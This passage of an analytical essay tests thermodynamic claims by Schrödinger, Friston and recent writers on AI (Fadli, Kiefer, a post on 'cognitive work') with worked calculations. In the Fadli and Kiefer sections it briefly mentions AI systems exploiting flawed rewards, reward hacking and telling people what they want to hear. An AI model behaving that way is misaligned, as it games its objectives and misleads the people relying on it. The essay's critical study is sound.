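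Others accept the simple cases. *Defining optimization* counts attractors in general as optimizers and reserves the more interesting behavior for agents. A reader suspected that a solar flare would qualify under Altair's draft. Altair agreed that it probably would, because he treats optimization as a weaker notion than agency, one that includes balls rolling into basins. A solar flare turns magnetic energy into heat, radiation and fast particles, so on this view some optimization does little besides produce entropy.

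Flint also describes retargetability, which the porter has and the ball and the coffee lack, although he doesn't make it a condition for optimization. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target while leaving it an optimizing system. Changing a few memory registers can make a robot put a vase somewhere else, but no such change makes a ball roll to a different place in the valley. A single word, "shed" or "outdoors," retargets the porter and determines whether the water's entropy rises or falls by 1,220 joules per kelvin.

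## The checks applied to published claims

Thermodynamics has such a strong reputation that telling people who know some physics that it supports your idea is almost like telling them you have a proof, as *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* observes. Schrödinger, Friston and three recent writers on AI have all appealed to it, some with much more justification than others.

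### Feeding on negative entropy

In *What Is Life?* (1944), the physicist Erwin Schrödinger wrote that organisms delay the decay into equilibrium by feeding on negative entropy. He meant that an organism stays highly ordered by getting rid of the entropy it inevitably produces. Merlo and Barandiaran count this among the early accounts in which an organism makes up for its low internal entropy by exporting entropy to its environment (*Beyond fatalism*, 2024).

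Schrödinger meant thermodynamic entropy, and his claim holds when we count the surroundings as well as the body. An adult who gives off 100 watts in a room at 293 kelvin adds about 29,500 joules per kelvin of entropy to the room each day and ends the day with roughly the same internal entropy.

The phrase "feeding on negative entropy" is misleading because it suggests that food is useful because it has less entropy than waste. When a body burns one mole of glucose (180 grams), the glucose and six moles of oxygen turn into carbon dioxide and water. According to standard tables for 25 °C, the glucose and oxygen have an entropy of 1,443 joules per kelvin and the products 1,702, a gain of 259. But the reaction also releases 2.8 million joules of heat, which adds about 9,400 joules per kelvin to the surroundings. The entropy difference between food and waste is therefore less than 3 percent of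 the total increase.

Some organisms even excrete matter with less entropy than their food. Certain bacteria live by combining hydrogen and oxygen into water. Two moles of hydrogen gas and one of oxygen gas have an entropy of 467 joules per kelvin, while the water they form has 140. The bacteria can live on this reaction because it releases up to 572,000 joules of heat, enough to add 1,900 joules per kelvin to the surroundings.

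Physicists objected to Schrödinger's wording, and he added a note to later editions. He wrote that for physicists alone he would have discussed free energy instead, but he thought the term would sound too much like "energy" to ordinary readers. He also conceded to the physicist Francis Simon that the energy content of food matters. At constant temperature and pressure, the relevant quantity is the Gibbs free energy G. If a reaction does no work, then

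−ΔG/T = (entropy gained by the matter) + (heat released)/T

The total entropy produced is thus the free energy used up divided by the temperature, or about 9,660 joules per kelvin for the mole of glucose. In his note, Schrödinger keeps his main idea but includes the heat, which the image of feeding leaves out.

"Low entropy" also needs a comparison, because an organism's entropy is low only relative to what the same matter would have after reacting and reaching equilibrium. The water in a newborn baby has an entropy of about 10,000 joules per kelvin, and the water in an adult about 160,000, so a person's entropy rises many times over as they grow up. Low entropy is also not enough to make something alive. Merlo and Barandiaran stress that biological organization is more than order, and Schrödinger expected that explaining it would take laws of physics unknown in his day.

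The corrected claim is that an organism maintains itself by using free energy and gives off enough heat and waste for total entropy to rise.

### Model weights as a state of low entropy

*Cognitive Work and AI Safety*, a post from December 2024, defines cognitive work as steering the world's information toward states that would rarely arise by chance. It compares the weights of a large language model, the numbers that training adjusts, to a boulder perched on a hillside. The boulder is just atoms, but its position allows it to do physical work. Similarly, the post describes the weights, which are just bits, as "in a state of extremely low entropy" and able to do cognitive work. It presents this mainly as another way to talk about AI safety. Concentrated cognitive work might harm people, as the heat and pressure inside a nuclear reactor would, because humans evolved to cope with a limited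 range of conditions.

A skeptical commenter asked what the laws of cognitive work are. The laws of thermodynamics let people account for physical work, but algorithms can be copied, and a password can unlock a lot of optimization at once. The commenter also pointed out that a model trained on labels from a cryptographic random number generator is useless, even though it has undergone as much optimization as a useful model.

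The reply was that the analogous laws are "just information theory." A model can reduce someone's uncertainty about a question only if a chain of variables that share mutual information connects the model to the question. Without such a chain, the model is like a power plant made of dark matter, which may have plenty of energy but no way to deliver it. A model trained on chemistry might rule out two of four possible answers to a chemistry question, which reduces the uncertainty by 1 bit.

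This reply is reasonable for Shannon entropy, though ruling out the correct answer along with a wrong one would also reduce the uncertainty by 1 bit. The reply does acknowledge that a model only approximates the truth. Another commenter tried to strengthen the analogy with a measure of complexity that counts a program's running time as well as its length. The post's author rejected this as confusing the issue and insisted that "what I am calling work is literally work." Another comment agreed and argued that training a model requires reducing entropy and therefore takes a minimum amount of work.

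That inference is wrong. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits in all. If every combination of bits is equally likely, each has a surprisal of 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits, including the random weights with which training starts. Unlike the random weights, the trained weights have a high optimization power, because very few combinations perform as well. The drive that stores them has the same thermodynamic entropy as before, to within about 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin.

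Training would require a minimum amount of heat only if it erased unknown bits. But a program usually generates the starting weights from a short seed, and anyone with the seed can reproduce them, so their algorithmic entropy is tiny. Training then adds information from the data, which almost certainly raises the algorithmic entropy of the weights.

Suppose instead that the starting weights came from physical noise, that nobody kept a record of them, and that training overwrote every bit. By Landauer's principle, the erasure must then release at least about 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules of heat at 300 kelvin. A training run that uses 30 megawatt-hours of electricity, a plausible amount for a model of this size, uses more than 10²⁰ times as much energy. Overwriting the noise with zeros would have the same minimum but produce a useless model.

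The comparison between the weights and a boulder pushed uphill fails when we want a second copy. Pushing another boulder up the hill takes as much work as pushing the first, but copying the weights onto a blank drive takes no more training and, in principle, almost no energy.

When a commenter asked how to measure cognitive work, the person who replied said they had nothing coherent to say yet, but suggested borrowing a method from physics. Physicists can infer how much work was done on a system from the change in its internal energy and the heat it exchanged. In a data center, nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, so this method would just measure electricity use. That would be the same for the model trained on random labels if the hardware performed the same operations.

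Very few possible weights perform as well as the trained ones, and training takes a great deal of physical work. But the amount of work depends on the algorithm and the hardware, and can't be calculated from the rarity of the weights. The thread also includes speculation that an AI would need a minimum amount of cognitive work to pose an existential threat, perhaps far more than economically useful tasks require. Such a capability threshold may exist, but thermodynamics doesn't imply one.

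### Friston's free-energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed the free-energy principle to explain how organisms stay within the limited range of states in which they can survive. Its central quantity is variational free energy, which comes from statistics. Let o be an observation and s its hidden cause. The organism has an internal model, called a generative model, that assigns them a joint probability P(o, s), and it has a current belief Q(s) about the cause. The variational free energy is

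F = Σ Q(s) log₂ [Q(s)/P(o, s)] = −log₂ P(o) + D(Q ‖ P(s | o))

Since the divergence D is never negative, F can't be smaller than the surprisal of the observation.

Suppose a lizard's model gives an 80 percent chance of being in the sun and a 20 percent chance of being in the shade. Its skin feels warm 90 percent of the time in the sun and 40 percent of the time in the shade, so the probability of feeling cold is 0.2. If the lizard feels cold, the surprisal is 2.32 bits. While it still believes there is an 80 percent chance that it is in the sun, F is 2.80 bits. Updating this to the correct 40 percent lowers F to 2.32 bits, the minimum for a cold sensation. To lower F further, the lizard has to move until it feels warm, which has a surprisal of only 0.32 bits.

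The long-run average of surprisal is at least the Shannon entropy of the observations, so an organism that keeps F low on average also keeps that entropy low. This is what Friston and other proponents mean when they say that organisms resist a tendency toward disorder. Kiefer (2025) similarly describes the principle in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, where agents limit their surprise and so keep the variables that define them close to target values.

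*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) first says, much as Schrödinger did, that organisms keep their internal entropy low by exchanging energy and matter with their surroundings. It then says that this requires minimizing internal entropy, "expressed as the Shannon entropy of the organism's generative model," with free energy as an upper bound. But these are different quantities, because exchanging heat and matter changes an organism's thermodynamic entropy, measured in joules per kelvin, while the Shannon entropy of its model is measured in bits and concerns the things the model describes.

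Shannon entropy and thermodynamic entropy can move in opposite directions. If a 70-kilogram person dies of cold and their body cools from 37 to 5 °C, the body's thermodynamic entropy falls by about 27,000 joules per kelvin. According to the free-energy principle, a living person tends to avoid states like a body temperature of 5 °C. Shivering makes body temperature more predictable, but it keeps the body's thermodynamic entropy higher than if the person cooled down, and it also heats the surroundings faster.

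Variational free energy has its name because it looks like the Helmholtz free energy, U − TS, where U is a system's energy and S its entropy. Both subtract an entropy from something called energy. In the variational version, however, this "energy" is the average of −log P(o, s), which has no joules in it. The two are directly related if P is the equilibrium distribution over a system's complete microstates and Q is the actual distribution. With F in natural units,

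k_B T × F = (U − TS) − (the value of U − TS at equilibrium)

The lizard's model is about sun and shade, not the lizard's microstates, so we can't infer from the fall of 0.48 bits how much energy its brain used. Kiefer mentions a stronger view, that the two free energies are identical up to units, but he describes it as a commitment to a particular way for brains to represent probabilities. We would have to show that brains work that way before converting the bits into joules.

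Critics have also questioned how widely the principle applies. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2022) examined simple linear systems and found that its assumptions held only in a narrow range of cases. Those cases excluded the asymmetry between perception and action that is typical of living things. Friston has compared the principle to the principle of least action in mechanics. On this view, experiments can test models built with the principle, but not the principle itself.

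Another objection is that an organism trying to avoid surprise should find a dark room and stay there. Friston and his colleagues replied that a person's model includes eating and moving around, so a long stay in a dark room would be very surprising. This answers the objection only because surprise depends on the person's model. Someone in a dark room still produces thermodynamic entropy at close to the usual rate.

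A defensible version of the claim is that organisms survive by keeping their sensations within a narrow range, and that variational free energy is an upper bound on how surprising those sensations are under the organism's own model. This does not determine whether the organism's thermodynamic entropy rises or falls.

### A second law for AI goals

Fadli (2025), in *The Second Law of Intelligence*, proposes that an AI system's "ethical entropy" rises unless people keep working to align it. The concern is real, since training can teach a system to exploit a flawed reward or to tell people what they want to hear. Fadli argues that far more settings of a model's weights produce misaligned than aligned behavior, so the randomness in training tends to push the model toward misalignment. Fadli calls the analogy with thermodynamics "not merely metaphorical."

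Ethical entropy is the Shannon entropy of a probability distribution over n goals that the system might be pursuing:

S = −Σ p(g_i) ln p(g_i)

S is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. Fadli describes it as a measure of divergence from intended goals, but the formula doesn't include the intended goal. A system that is certain to pursue the wrong goal has S = 0, the same as a perfectly aligned one. Fadli comes close to acknowledging this by writing that S = 0 means perfect alignment "if that goal is the intended one."

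Fadli's theorem is that S, the Shannon entropy of the probabilities over n possible goals, never falls without corrective feedback. Fadli derives this from an equation in which the entropy production rate is never negative, then argues that noise and flawed rewards supply this production. But S can't exceed ln n, so if all the goals start out equally likely, any change in their probabilities lowers it. S also falls when a system trained on a flawed reward becomes more certain of the wrong goal, which is one of the failures the theory is supposed to explain.

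According to the paper, "alignment work" keeps the system stable if its rate exceeds

γ_crit = (λ_max/2) ln N

where N is the number of weights and λ_max measures how strongly the model's behavior responds to changes in them. For N = 7 billion and λ_max = 1.2, this is 13.6. Fadli finds it encouraging that the threshold grows only with the logarithm of the model's size. The derivation assumes that training effectively explores a number of dimensions proportional to ln N, and Fadli agrees that this needs a more rigorous justification. The paper's table also gives 29.58 and 37.78 for two larger systems, where the formula gives 29.1 and 37.0.

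Fadli tested the theory by simulating what the paper calls a 7-billion-parameter language model. The simulation solved the theory's own equation numerically and didn't train or run a language model. In 20 trials without alignment work, S rose from 0.32 to an average of 1.69 nats, with a standard deviation of 1.08. In 20 trials with alignment work at 20.4, 1.5 times the threshold, S fell to 0.00.

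The starting value of 0.32 nats corresponds to a 90 percent probability for the intended goal and 10 percent for one other goal. With only two goals, S cannot exceed 0.69 nats, so an average of 1.69 nats requires at least six goals. Most of these must have started with almost no probability.

Fadli reports a t-statistic of −14.2 for the difference between the two conditions and a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. The t-statistic calculated from the reported means and standard deviations is only about 7 in magnitude. That is still large, but it shows only that an equation with a term for removing entropy ends at a lower entropy than the same equation without that term.

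The paper also reports runs with only one source of entropy at a time. From a starting value of 0.32 nats, S rose by 0.80 to 1.12 with noise alone, by 0.57 to 0.89 with flawed rewards alone, and by 1.37 to 1.69 with both. Fadli takes the higher combined value as a sign of "synergistic interaction," but the two separate increases add up to exactly the combined one, as one would expect from an equation that adds their rates.

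The theory has a "temperature" and a "Boltzmann constant," but both are effective quantities, and the temperature represents the amount of noise in training. A data center's thermodynamic entropy production depends on its power use, regardless of its models' goals, so additional alignment training would raise it. Fadli calls the simulation a simplified abstraction, recommends measuring ethical entropy in real language models, and allows that a system with formally verified alignment might avoid the drift.

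*Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework* (2026) uses a similar term more cautiously. It calls intelligence entropy an engineering principle, not a physical law, and warns that equating it with thermodynamic entropy would create false expectations of precise measurement. But it wrongly says that the two differ because people can suppress intelligence entropy from outside. A freezer also lowers the thermodynamic entropy of water from outside. The paper compares an isolated physical system with an AI system that isn't isolated.

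Minor rewording can't fix the claim of a second law of intelligence, because S can fall when a system becomes less aligned. One could instead measure misalignment by −ln p(intended goal), which is 0.11 nats at a probability of 90 percent and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Experiments would be needed to find out whether this measure tends to rise during training, and the answer may differ between training methods.

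### Living agents as entropy maximizers

Schrödinger and Friston emphasize that organisms resist disorder, whereas Kiefer says that living agents maximize entropy under constraints. He is asking what an AI system would need in order to value something rather than merely behave well. A digital computer has to suppress random fluctuations in its transistors to run programs correctly. In a living agent, he argues, such fluctuations contribute to decisions and make genuine desires possible. He therefore expects digital agents to lack motives of their own, and sees reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in ways its designers didn't intend, as a symptom of this. Kiefer asks readers to take his claim about entropy "in terms of physics (hardware)" and not only as a description of an objective function.

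Much of his support comes from theories of motivation whose entropies aren't physical. In one of them, called empowerment, an agent favors states in which its actions have high mutual information with their results. If an agent has four buttons that each open a different door, and it presses them at random, the choice of door has 2 bits of entropy and the mutual information is also 2 bits. If a random device opens the doors instead, the entropy is still 2 bits, but the mutual information is zero. These values would be the same if the doors were images on a screen.

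Kiefer also cites work by Alex Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer on "causal path entropy." Physics Today's *simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* (2013) describes this as a quantity related to ordinary entropy. It measures the number of arrangements a system could pass through on its way to possible future states. Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated a force that maximizes it, and this force moved a particle to the middle of its box. A gas molecule at equilibrium, however, is equally likely to be anywhere in the box, so keeping a particle in the middle lowers the Shannon entropy of its position. The simulated force is therefore not a consequence of the second law.

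Kiefer's claim is true when read strictly as physics, but then it applies to everything. When a system at constant temperature and volume lowers its Helmholtz free energy without doing work, the total entropy of the system and its surroundings rises. Kiefer acknowledges that one can describe every physical system, including the computers that run AI, as maximizing entropy under constraints. A 700-watt graphics processor adds entropy to a room seven times as fast as a 100-watt person.

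Lowering free energy also doesn't have to raise the system's own entropy. When the water that the porter left outdoors in Step 6 froze, its free energy fell, and its entropy fell by 1,220 joules per kelvin. The same can happen with variational free energy. When the lizard feels warm and raises its confidence that it is in the sun from 80 to 90 percent, F falls, and so does the entropy of its belief, from 0.72 to 0.47 bits.

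Kiefer also suggests that living things are channels for dissipating free energy efficiently, and that they ultimately serve the growth of entropy. Merlo and Barandiaran criticize an earlier version of this idea by Swenson, who proposed that nature takes whichever available paths produce entropy fastest. Swenson's example is a house in winter, which loses heat through its walls and cracks, and much faster when a window opens. Merlo and Barandiaran point out that the temperature difference doesn't open the window, and that people build houses to keep heat in.

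Organisms store energy too. Burning 10 kilograms of body fat would add about 1.2 million joules per kelvin to the surroundings, yet people carry that much fat for years. One can always say that a body produces entropy as fast as its constraints allow, but Merlo and Barandiaran object that the constraints then need explaining. They accept that maximum-entropy principles can help researchers investigate how a system is structured, but not that these principles explain why organisms have purposes.

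Kiefer's argument is distinctive for its claim about fluctuations. He mentions Sander Van de Cruys's suggestion that replacing a software random number generator with a physical one would be a first step toward the right kind of computing. The two differ physically, since a short program can reproduce the software generator's output but not a long record of thermal noise. But in practice an agent would behave the same way with either one, and we can't use the second law to decide whether only the agent with the physical generator wants anything. Cells also suppress noise when it would do harm, as when enzymes correct errors in newly copied DNA. Kiefer accepts that life needs such constraints, but thinks they can't account for desires by themselves.

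Kiefer anticipates the objection that entropy depends on a somewhat arbitrary choice of macroscopic description, and admits that he uses the distinction between microscopic and macroscopic loosely. He replies that maximum-entropy inference has the same structure wherever one draws that distinction. That is correct, but the structure also applies to dice and simulated agents, so it can't justify treating the claim as physics. Kiefer also notes that, by his account, plankton are deeply aligned with humans. He concludes that sharing this kind of motivation is necessary for genuine alignment but doesn't guarantee agreement on any particular values.

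The physical part of the claim should therefore be only that living agents, like everything else, raise total entropy within their constraints. Kiefer may still be right that an agent can have its own motives only if physical fluctuations help shape its decisions. But this is a hypothesis about minds, and the second law holds whether or not it is true.
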